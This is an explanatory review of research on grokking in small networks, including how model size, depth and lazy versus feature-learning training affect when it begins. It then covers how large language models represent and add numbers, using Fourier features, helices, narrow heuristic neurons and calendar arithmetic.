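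Memorisation time depended mainly on the capacity fraction f, the number of bits in the dataset divided by the estimated capacity of the network. Across all the primes, Song and Ye fitted

memorisation time ≈ 12.068 × exp(11.109 f)

for values of f between 0.018 and 0.513. Doubling the number of parameters halves f. If f falls from 0.4 to 0.2, memorisation time drops from about 1,030 passes to 110. Generalisation time falls much less, to a little under half, because it is roughly proportional to P^−1.11, where P is the total parameter count. Memorisation is slower in small networks but speeds up faster with size, so it eventually catches up.

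The formula underestimates the slowest cases, because the averages behind it leave out runs that had not finished after 5,000 passes. For the network with 113,500 parameters, it gives about 2,700 passes, roughly a quarter of what the two long runs needed.

### Predicting where grokking begins

For predictions, Song and Ye fitted memorisation time again on a selected range of capacity fractions and combined the result with a formula for generalisation time:

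memorisation time = 2.94 × exp(15.5 f)

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^−0.452 × P^−1.11

For p = 113, these two formulas give the following values.

| Parameters P | Capacity fraction f | Memorisation time (passes) | Generalisation time (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 0.28 | 210 | 120 |
| 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.18 | 50 | 80 |

The times cross at about 240,000 parameters, but in the experiments grokking began in smaller networks. A network with 138,000 parameters had a positive delay in all ten runs, although the shortest delay was only two passes.

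The main test used the crossing of the measured times instead of the fitted formulas. Over ten primes from 97 to 139, the model size at the crossing and the size at which consistent grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988. But the crossing systematically overestimated the onset size, which was typically about 32% below the prediction. It still predicted onset better than capacity alone did, which supports the idea that learning speed matters as well as storage.

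Song and Ye have no explanation for the 32% offset. The division examples may be easier to fit than random ones, because a partly formed general circuit already gets some of them right. Training accuracy would then reach 99% sooner than expected from the random-label test, and a delay would appear in smaller networks.

Two limitations make the high correlation less impressive. First, the researchers fitted and evaluated their statistical comparisons on the same ten primes, which is a small sample. Second, generalisation time and the grokking delay come from the same record of validation accuracy, so the predictor and the outcome are partly the same measurement. Song and Ye therefore call the crossing an empirical diagnostic rather than an independent forecast.

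Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout, which randomly disables part of the network, but measured validation accuracy without it. On random labels, measuring training accuracy without dropout at the end of each pass made memorisation look 2 to 14 times faster, with the largest change in narrow networks. Some of the generalisation may therefore look immediate only because dropout lowered training accuracy. The three regimes could still appear if both accuracies were measured without dropout, but their boundaries would probably move.

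The relationship held in several other settings, though with different offsets. For modular addition and multiplication, the rank correlations over five primes were 1.0 and 0.9, but grokking began about 60% below the crossing. When the researchers changed the share of pairs used for training, they could locate both the crossing and the onset in 14 of 25 cases, and the correlation across those 14 was 0.982. Changing the scale of the initial weights left only 5 usable cases out of 15, too few for a conclusion. Predicting the onset in a new setting would require measuring the offset again.

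These results also appear to conflict with the model-wise grokking reported by Davies and colleagues. They found that widening a network that had only memorised could make it generalise, whereas Song and Ye found that widening a network that generalised at once could make it memorise first. But Davies and colleagues fixed the length of training and checked which networks had generalised by the end, while Song and Ye measured how long after memorising each network generalised. Song and Ye also used weight decay 100,000 times stronger than the value Davies and colleagues typically used. The effect of size on grokking therefore depends on the training settings.

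### An upper limit that depends on the dataset

The formulas also predict that grokking disappears for larger primes. A larger prime p means more training pairs, so a network needs more parameters to keep f the same. At a fixed f, memorisation time doesn't change, but generalisation time falls roughly as p^−2.9 because the network is larger. Raising p by 10% therefore shortens generalisation time by about a quarter. When p is large enough, generalisation is faster than memorisation at every model size.

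Writing γ for 15.5 and b for 1.11, setting the two times equal gives

γf − b ln(γf) = R(p),

where R(p) collects everything that depends only on the prime and falls as p rises. The left side has a minimum of b(1 − ln b), at γf = b. Once R(p) is below that minimum, the equation has no solution, which happens at p = 167.89, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. According to the formulas, no network of any size groks consistently beyond that point.

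The experiments agree with the trend but not with the exact limit. The range of sizes that grokked consistently narrowed as p increased, and none of the sizes tested at p = 193, 197 or 199 had a delay in all ten runs. But five sizes beyond the predicted limit still did: three at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191.

The limit also relies on extrapolation, because the formulas put it at f = 0.07 but the memorisation fit covers only values above 0.22. Both times are about nine passes at the limit, so a difference of one pass can decide whether a run counts as grokking. At p = 197, a network with 3.3 million parameters had a delay of one or two passes in eight of ten runs and no delay in the other two, so it did not count as grokking. In a separate comparison with only five runs per size, a network of that size was the first to grok consistently. The measured times crossed at all six primes tested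 between 173 and 197, where the formulas predict no crossing. It is safer to say that the delay shrinks to almost nothing on large datasets than that it vanishes at a particular prime.

A clear onset of grokking returned when Song and Ye reduced the training data at p = 197 from half of the pairs. Grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs, 210,000 with 30%, and 110,000 with 25%. The amount of data relative to the size of the network matters more than either alone.

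By a rough calculation, language models are far from this situation. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If about 1.69 nats of the loss on each token is unpredictable, that is 2.4 bits per token, or nearly 50 bits per parameter. These small transformers stored less than one bit per parameter. A language model's capacity may differ, but hardly by a factor of 60, so such a model can't memorise its whole training set before it generalises. If grokking occurs in pretraining, a claim discussed later, it would have to involve smaller parts of the data.

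### Depth

Song and Ye varied model size almost entirely by changing width. They also tried networks with 2 to 10 layers, but could locate both the crossing and the onset in only 2 of 25 cases, so their results provide little evidence about depth.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) studied how depth affects grokking in MLPs. They trained them on addition modulo 97, using 20% of all input pairs, for at least 400,000 steps.

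| Layers | Network and training | Runs that grokked | Average delay in those runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain, width 256 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 |
| 4 | Plain, width 256 | 0 of 5 | None |
| 4 | Plain, width 512, weaker weight decay, higher learning rate | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 8 | Residual connections and normalisation, width 512 | 3 of 5 | 33,300 |

They conclude from the failure of the plain 4-layer networks and the recovery of the 8-layer ones that deeper networks need stabilising features such as residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. But the comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the 8-layer networks were also twice as wide and had normalisation and a cap on the size of updates. The plain 4-layer networks also grokked in every run without residual connections once the width, weight decay and learning rate were changed.

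Manir and Rupa explain the failures at 4 layers in two different ways. In one passage they say the network cannot escape its memorised solution, and in another that weight decay is too strong for it to memorise at all. They list no time at which these networks fitted the training set, which is more consistent with the second explanation. The average delay is shorter at 8 layers than at 2, but this comparison isn't informative because a single 2-layer run with a delay of 210,000 steps dominates the 2-layer average. The other three successful 2-layer runs averaged 26,000 steps.

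In their comparison of architectures, with training settings chosen separately for each, a one-layer transformer had an average delay of 50,800 steps and a 4-layer MLP had one of 45,600. In earlier runs with poorly matched settings, the transformer's delay had been more than twice as long. Differences that seem to come from architecture or depth can therefore come from the optimiser and weight decay.

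### Lazy training and feature learning

Width can also change how a network learns. In lazy training, a network fits its data while its internal features barely change from their random starting values. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the features adapt to the task. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking happens when a network starts in the lazy regime and learns useful features only later.

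In the lazy regime, the output f for an input x follows a straight-line approximation around the initial weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how a small change in each weight affects the network's output. Because this gradient stays fixed at its initial value, the network behaves like a linear model with random features.

A network with a single weight, w, shows how a large output scale, α, puts training in this regime. Suppose w starts at 1, the output is α(w² − 1) and the target is 1. If α = 1, w must grow to 1.41 to fit the target, and the gradient, 2αw, rises by 41%. If α = 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the gradient rises by 0.5%. Because the gradient hardly changes at the larger scale, the straight-line approximation stays accurate.

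Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while a feature-learning network needs on the order of D. Between those two amounts, the network can fit the training set lazily but has to learn features to do well on the test set. Increasing α lengthened the delay before generalisation, and reducing α removed it. On the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition, setting α to 0.15 almost eliminated grokking without changing the number of parameters.

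Whether a network groks also depends on its initial features. If they already suit the task, even lazy training generalises quickly. If they suit it very badly, the network may never generalise from the data it has. Grokking occurs between these extremes, and only if the dataset is large enough for the network to generalise but too small for training and test loss to fall together.

This account conflicts with that of Varma and colleagues on the role of weight decay. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, in a network whose weights grew during training. A preference for circuits with small weights can't explain that case. They accept that weight decay may help in other cases by pushing a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) mathematically analyses such a sequence, in which training quickly reaches the lazy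 solution and then slowly moves towards the feature-learning solution. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

Adding width can make training lazier, meaning that the network's features change less as it learns. Under common rules for setting the initial weights, more weights contribute to each output, so each one has to move less to fit the same data. In the limit of infinite width under these rules, the features don't change at all. A researcher who widens a network may therefore also slow its feature learning, and could mistake a longer delay before grokking for a direct effect of having more parameters.

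Song and Ye used the same initialisation rule and learning rate at every width, so their experiments can't separate these effects. Larger networks mostly generalised sooner, whereas increasing laziness should have delayed generalisation, so laziness was probably not the main influence over most of their range. Zhong and colleagues' finding that wider networks switch from the clock to the pizza algorithm at a higher attention rate has the same problem. The higher rate could be due to the number of parameters or to a change in how strongly different parts of the network learn.

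### What stays the same when the regime is fixed

Researchers can change a network's width without making training lazier by using the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates with width so that features change by a similar amount at any width. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) used μP in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* to compare image networks and transformers of different widths during training.

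Sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss curves, gave the correct answer similar scores on individual test examples, and had similar distributions of inputs to their neurons. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the attention weights became nearly identical as width increased. The number of heads stayed fixed in these comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model with more heads would divide the computation among them in the same way.

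The width needed for this agreement depended on the task. On a simple image task with 5 million pictures, networks with a width of 128 matched wider ones throughout training. The required width was close to 512 on ImageNet, a harder image collection, and about 4,000 for one pass through the Wikipedia text. Narrower networks followed the same loss curve at first and then fell behind, with the narrowest falling behind earliest.

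Narrow networks fell behind partly because their results vary more between runs and partly because they have a systematic disadvantage. When Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks, the average was still worse than a single wide network. In a simplified model, the researchers traced this disadvantage to narrow networks placing more of the task in patterns that they learn slowly.

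These findings suggest that width alone need not change what a network learns, provided the network is wide enough and the regime stays fixed. They are weaker evidence about which algorithms networks learn, because Vyas and colleagues did not trace any circuits. Two networks with similar attention weights could process the information differently in their MLPs.

The agreement was also weakest under the conditions in which grokking usually occurs. When Vyas and colleagues trained image networks on the same data many times, the gaps in training loss between widths persisted even among the widest networks. With half the labels deliberately wrong, some averages of narrower networks did better on test data than averages of wider ones. Grokking experiments typically use many passes over a small dataset and networks with widths far below 4,000. Repeating Song and Ye's measurements under μP and checking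 which circuit each network learns would show whether the onset of grokking depends on the number of parameters itself or on how training changes with width.

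## Whether large language models represent numbers in the same way

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, without the fixed modulus used to train the small networks in grokking experiments. For a language model, 60 + 60 should equal 120, not 7 as it would modulo 113. Researchers have nevertheless found circles in these models' representations of numbers, much like those in the small networks. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of this finding and argue that the better-known one is weak evidence.

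### Periodic spikes and separable classes

The better-known version concerns the embedding matrix. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. If one takes the 1,000 embedding vectors in numerical order, a Fourier transform measures how strongly they vary with each period. The result has sharp spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found these spikes in every system they examined that had learned from natural text, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models of other designs and the much simpler word embeddings that came before them. They even found them in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no learning at all. (Presumably people write round numbers more often than others.)

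The stronger version is that a number's vector reveals its remainder. For a modulus of 10, the numbers fall into ten residue classes, one for each last digit. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing. With T equally common classes,

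κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1, or 100%. A κ of 85% at modulus 10 means that the probe names the right last digit about 87% of the time.

A spike does not guarantee a high κ, because its total strength depends only on how far apart the average vectors of the classes are. Classification also depends on how widely the numbers within each class are spread. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with embeddings that consist of a single number:

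embedding of n = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten classes. With B = 31, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie at 35, 66 and 97, and numbers with other last digits fill the gaps (13 is at 46 and 21 at 67). A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten stretches, so its accuracy is hardly better than guessing, even though the class averages are as far apart as before and the spectrum has the same peak. The general theorem states that a probe can work only if there is some power at the period, but that no amount of power guarantees it will work.

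This happens in trained networks too. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The transformer's embeddings scored 96% at modulus 2 and 85% at modulus 10. An LSTM's embeddings had a stronger signal at period 10 but scored at chance for every modulus. Their variation within each class was so large, and so uneven across directions, that it obscured the periodic signal.

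The comparison is slightly unfair to the LSTM, because the researchers trained it with a different optimiser. With the LSTM's optimiser, the transformer scored 72% instead of 85%. The LSTM was also somewhat smaller, at 232 million parameters. Neither difference explains why the LSTM scored at chance. Adding residual connections raised its score to 85% at modulus 2 and 39% at modulus 10.

Fu and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues' study among those that inferred modular structure from a spectrum. Their criticism applies to the embedding spectrum but not to Nanda's ablations, which showed directly that the small network stops working without its key frequencies. For language models, the spikes alone are weak evidence, so the argument depends on the probes and causal tests below.

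### What makes the classes separable

To find out which information in the text produces separable classes, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer fixed and removed one kind of information at a time.

| Restriction during training | κ at modulus 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77% |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72% |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53% |
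| The model sees 8 tokens at a time | 52% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45% |
| The model sees 2 tokens at a time | 41% |
| Runs of numbers come from other documents | 29% |
| Each number is a random draw with the usual frequencies | Chance |

All the restricted models had nearly the same spikes. In the last row, the text around a number carries no information about it, so how often each number appears is enough to produce spikes. Separable classes require more information than that. The words around a number help (scores fell to 29% when the researchers broke that link), as do other numbers nearby, but no single source accounts for the full score.

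The original model also learned much faster than the random-draw model when the researchers trained both further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separable classes, because replacing every number at random also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text.

During pretraining, the strength of the spikes and the probe accuracy both grew smoothly from the beginning, without the phase change seen in grokking. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the steady supply of new text, which gives the model no small, fixed set of examples to memorise first. But the curves average over up to 1,000 numbers, so they would look smooth even if the vectors of individual numbers changed abruptly at different times.

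### From 124 million to 671 billion parameters

Fu and colleagues ran the same probe on eight published models. The next table gives κ in per cent; negative values are slightly worse than guessing.

| Model | Parameters | Mod 2 | Mod 5 | Mod 10 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 | Mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
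| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

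The classes for moduli 2, 5 and 10 are almost perfectly separable in all eight models, across a 5,000-fold range of sizes. GPT-2 scores higher at modulus 10 than the transformer Fu and colleagues trained themselves, despite having less than half as many parameters, so size does not seem to limit this structure.

The remaining columns do change. Remainders modulo 3 become separable in some models with a few billion parameters, and remainders modulo 7 and 9 only in DeepSeek-V3. Within the Llama models, the score at modulus 3 rises with size, from 34% to 74% to nearly 100%. Across families, size predicts the score poorly, since Mamba-2.8B far outscores the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. DeepSeek-V3 is also newer than most of the others and differs in architecture and training data, so we can't attribute its separable remainders modulo 7 to size alone. Larger models appear to keep the small models'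 structure and add to it, which fits the quantization model described earlier, though a probe shows only that information is present.

Longer numbers, up to 999,999, are a harder test because they take two or three tokens. The last token doesn't identify the whole number, so the model has to combine information across positions. The researchers probed the running vector at the last token in the middle layer. In seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, κ was between 98% and 100% at modulus 10 and between 88% and 99% at modulus 1,000, but at chance for modulus 7. The researchers did not run this test on DeepSeek-V3, so the evidence at 671 billion parameters covers only the embeddings of single-token numbers.

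### Filtering waves out of a model

A probe can find structure that the model never uses. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model depends on its periodic features when it adds. They further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in words. It answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly.

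When the running vector at each layer was converted directly into scores for the possible answers, the top answer between layers 20 and 30 was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers refined it. The same conversion, applied to the output of each attention layer and each MLP, showed that some outputs raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers. Over the whole test set, the strongest short-period waves in these scores had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

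The table shows why a model would need both kinds of output. It gives the height of four waves that peak at 108, assuming for simplicity that all have the same strength.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| 113 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.998 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |

The short waves rule out 109 and 113 but can't distinguish 108 from 118. The long wave separates 108 from 118 only by a small margin, and it barely separates 108 from 109. If the long wave is slightly off, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of 10.

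Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long or the short waves from the layer outputs and measured the accuracy that remained.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

As expected, without long waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but mostly got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. The researchers conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainder. In the last row, however, removing the short waves from both lowers accuracy by far more than the two separate losses combined, so the MLPs must be able to supply much of the remainder when attention does not.

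Pretraining mattered a great deal. The same network trained on the addition task from random weights reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no short waves. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it a pretrained model's embeddings and kept them fixed.

The filtering experiments concern one fine-tuned model, so they don't establish how an ordinary language model adds. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in the layer outputs of two models without fine-tuning, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), when the prompt contained four worked examples. When these models answered incorrectly, they were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2. The same was true of every error by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals the researchers could not inspect. Such errors fit the wave account, but any method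 that handles the last digit separately would also produce them, including column addition with a mistake in the carry.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, add two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama answered 98% of the sums correctly, and the other two answered about 80% correctly.

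They proposed that a model represents a number a by its size and by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The running vector at the token for a is then a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle gives a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. It has nine coordinates, though the sine for T = 2 is zero for every whole number. The number 27 sits at 252° on the circle of period 10 and at 97.2° on the circle of period 100, while 35 sits at 180° and 126°. Adding the angles on each circle and removing any full turn gives 72° and 223.2°, the positions of 62.

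To test the fit causally, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the vector at that number's token with the helix's prediction for the right number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer and compared it with the effect of inserting other approximations. The figures below are for GPT-J, at the layer where each approximation had its largest effect.

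| What the researchers inserted | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the full effect and the circles alone recover 82%, so the straight line contributes little. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result does not come merely from having many adjustable constants. The helix fits less well on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, the nine directions of greatest variation raised the logit by 6.65, while the helix raised it by only 5.16, so the vectors must contain something useful for multiplication that the helix does not capture.

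Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation in GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b. From layer 19 on, the MLPs and a few heads convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads gave 84% of the effect of patching them all. The model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly when the researchers fixed all but 1% of the MLP neurons at their averages. Replacing the inputs to these remaining neurons with formulas made of the same waves preserved about three-quarters of the performance.

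This differs from Zhou's account, in which attention determines the remainder. The two accounts may be compatible. In GPT-J, five of the 20 heads act late, taking input from earlier MLPs and writing the answer's helix to the output. If GPT-2 XL has similar heads, its attention layers could appear to compute remainders that the MLPs had already computed. Fine-tuning or differences between the models could also explain the discrepancy.

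Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure a clock, after the angle-adding algorithm in small networks. Their evidence covers the inputs and outputs of the crucial MLPs, but they say they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. That step, forming products of waves, is where the clock and pizza procedures differ. The results therefore support addition on circles without showing which of the two procedures GPT-J uses, if it uses either. The helix for a + b also had a weaker causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models. The researchers suspect that Llama's different type of MLP is the cause, and suggest that the clock may be one of several methods a model combines.

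### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes similar models very differently. It covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with operands and answers that fit in one token. In Llama3-8B, patching revealed a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

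They then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of operands. Many neurons showed recognisable patterns. One fired for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first operand was even, or when the result had a particular remainder. For 226 − 68 = 158, several rules apply at once, and each raises the score of 158 slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if there was enough overlap between the inputs that activated it most strongly and the inputs the rule covers.

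When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Disabling the neurons for all the rules that apply to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for other rules. The effect occurred in models of different sizes, and the researchers report similar results for Llama3-70B. Among these studies, that pair of Llama models comes closest to tracing the addition circuit across sizes within one family.

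The rules also developed gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. More of the final rule neurons appeared over that period, and at each checkpoint those already present accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution on average. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, though they can't rule one out before step 23,000, when the model was still poor at arithmetic.

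Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced addition in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, and the other determines its last digit. According to ht0324's review of the study, the model uses features that work like entries in a lookup table. One of them activates when one input ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, any estimate from 91 to 99 combined with a last digit of 5 gives 95. This resembles Zhou's division into size and remainder, but in a model that nobody had fine-tuned for addition.

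### What the evidence excludes

The helix experiments rule out a model that represents numbers as unrelated labels and looks up each sum separately, because nine coordinates could then hardly replace the whole vector. They also rule out a model that uses only a number's position along a line, since the polynomial performed badly. They do not show how the neurons use the helix. A neuron that applies a narrow rule could use it just as well as one that carries out a step of the clock algorithm.

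Nikankin's experiments likewise rule out a table of memorised sums, because most of the neurons respond to patterns that cover many pairs. They also show that different neurons matter for different prompts, but this doesn't rule out an algorithm based on waves. A neuron that responds to a wave of period 10 fires most strongly for one last digit, and disabling it would mainly cause errors in sums with that digit. In Nanda's small network, too, each neuron responds most to certain pairs, and only the combined output adds angles. The range rules are harder to explain with waves, because a neuron that fires only for results between 150 and 180 isn't periodic.

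Part of the dispute is therefore about the level of description, as it was for the clock and the pizza. A sharper test would be to check whether the rules fit together in a regular way, so that neurons sharing a period cover all its remainders and together identify the correct one. A collection of unrelated rules would not be expected to do this.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such an arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 18, they identified 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, that write to the part of the running vector that represents the sum. Setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds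 an arrow, scaled by how strongly it fires, to the circle for its period. The arrows in a group add up to one that points to the sum's remainder after division by the period. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 10 and 20 both point to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either number.

Individually, most of these neurons would probably count as narrow rules. Together they perform the same computation as a Fourier circuit, which favours the wave description for this layer. Two of them handle parity, and disabling only those two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. The later layers, which turn the sum into a token, may still use rules like those Nikankin and colleagues describe.

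The design of Llama's MLPs may also explain how the products arise. In these gated MLPs, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input, applies a non-linear function to one, and multiplies the two. Feucht and colleagues found that on calendar problems, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one operand through the first sum and the other through the second. Such a neuron can multiply a function of a by a function of b directly, which the neurons of Nanda's network and GPT-J can't do. On plain addition, the separation is less clear because all 28 neurons responded to both operands through both sums.

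Work on longer sums suggests that models also use other mechanisms. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a study by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that store a three-digit number as one token. It also describes a model by Wen and colleagues in which errors on sums of about ten digits tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. A helix with four periods, fitted to numbers below 100, doesn't cover carries over ten digits.

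### Days and months

Arithmetic on weekdays and months is closer to modular addition, since five months after October is March. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and plotted the vectors at the token for the day or month. At many layers, the days or months lay around a circle when plotted along the two directions of greatest variation. The test covered 49 combinations of day and interval, and 144 of month and interval.

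They interpreted the circles as something the models compute with. But they also found the circles in GPT-2, which can hardly do calendar arithmetic, so something else must be able to produce them.

Word co-occurrence is a likely cause. Fu and colleagues report that Karkada and colleagues (2026) found similar curved arrangements for months, years and places in word2vec, a simple method that learns vectors from which words appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues traced these arrangements to a symmetry in the text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar.

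A small example shows why this symmetry leads to a circle. Suppose each weekday has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with the days before and after it, and 0 with the rest. In a 7 × 7 table of these values, each row is the previous one shifted by one place. The basic patterns (eigenvectors) of any symmetric table of this kind are waves around the week. In this table, the wave with k cycles per week has strength 2 + 2 cos(2πk/7), which is 4 for k = 0, where all days are treated alike, and 3.25, 1.55 and 0.20 for k = 1, 2 and 3. A method that keeps only the strongest patterns that distinguish the days will keep the sine and cosine for k = 1, which place the seven days in order around a circle, although no step involves adding days.

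Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its circular representations to calculate answers. For intervals within one cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. The researchers found that when asked for the month six months after August, it first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary addition mechanism and then converts 14 to February, rather than going straight to February by adding on the circle of months.

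The clearest evidence comes from moving the intermediate result between prompts. The researchers searched for a few directions in the running vector that carry the result and replaced the vector's components along them. Inserting the components from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Inserting those from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Components from two questions that both lead to September, with sums of 9 and 21, made the model output different numbers. The numbers would have been the same if the components represented the result as a position on a circle of 12 months.

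Further results agree with this. At the final position, the circle of months or days appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 had combined the two inputs. All but one of the neurons that matter for calendar questions were among the 28 that matter for addition, and their periods were 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. Even when the model got a month question wrong, such as what comes twenty months after October, the intermediate result was the correct sum in 63% of the interventions. In those cases the error must have come from converting the sum into a month, a step the researchers did not trace. The finding also comes from a single model, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models do the same.

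*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes even that the weekdays form a continuous ring. In natural text, a weekday's vector can land between two days, which might mean that it has moved around the ring or that the context has shifted all seven days together. The paper separates these possibilities by ending the same passage with each weekday in turn and subtracting the average of the seven vectors from each. Any account in which a model adds by rotation requires a ring that the vectors can move along.

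### Comparison with the small-network circuit

The circuit for addition modulo 113 and the one in language models both represent numbers by angles and combine several periods to single out one answer, but the periods have different origins. The five key frequencies of Nanda's network correspond to periods of about 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2, and other runs settled on other values. The task doesn't favour any particular frequency, because with a prime modulus, multiplying all the numbers by a constant can turn any frequency into any other without changing the rules of addition. The random initial weights therefore determine which ones a network learns.

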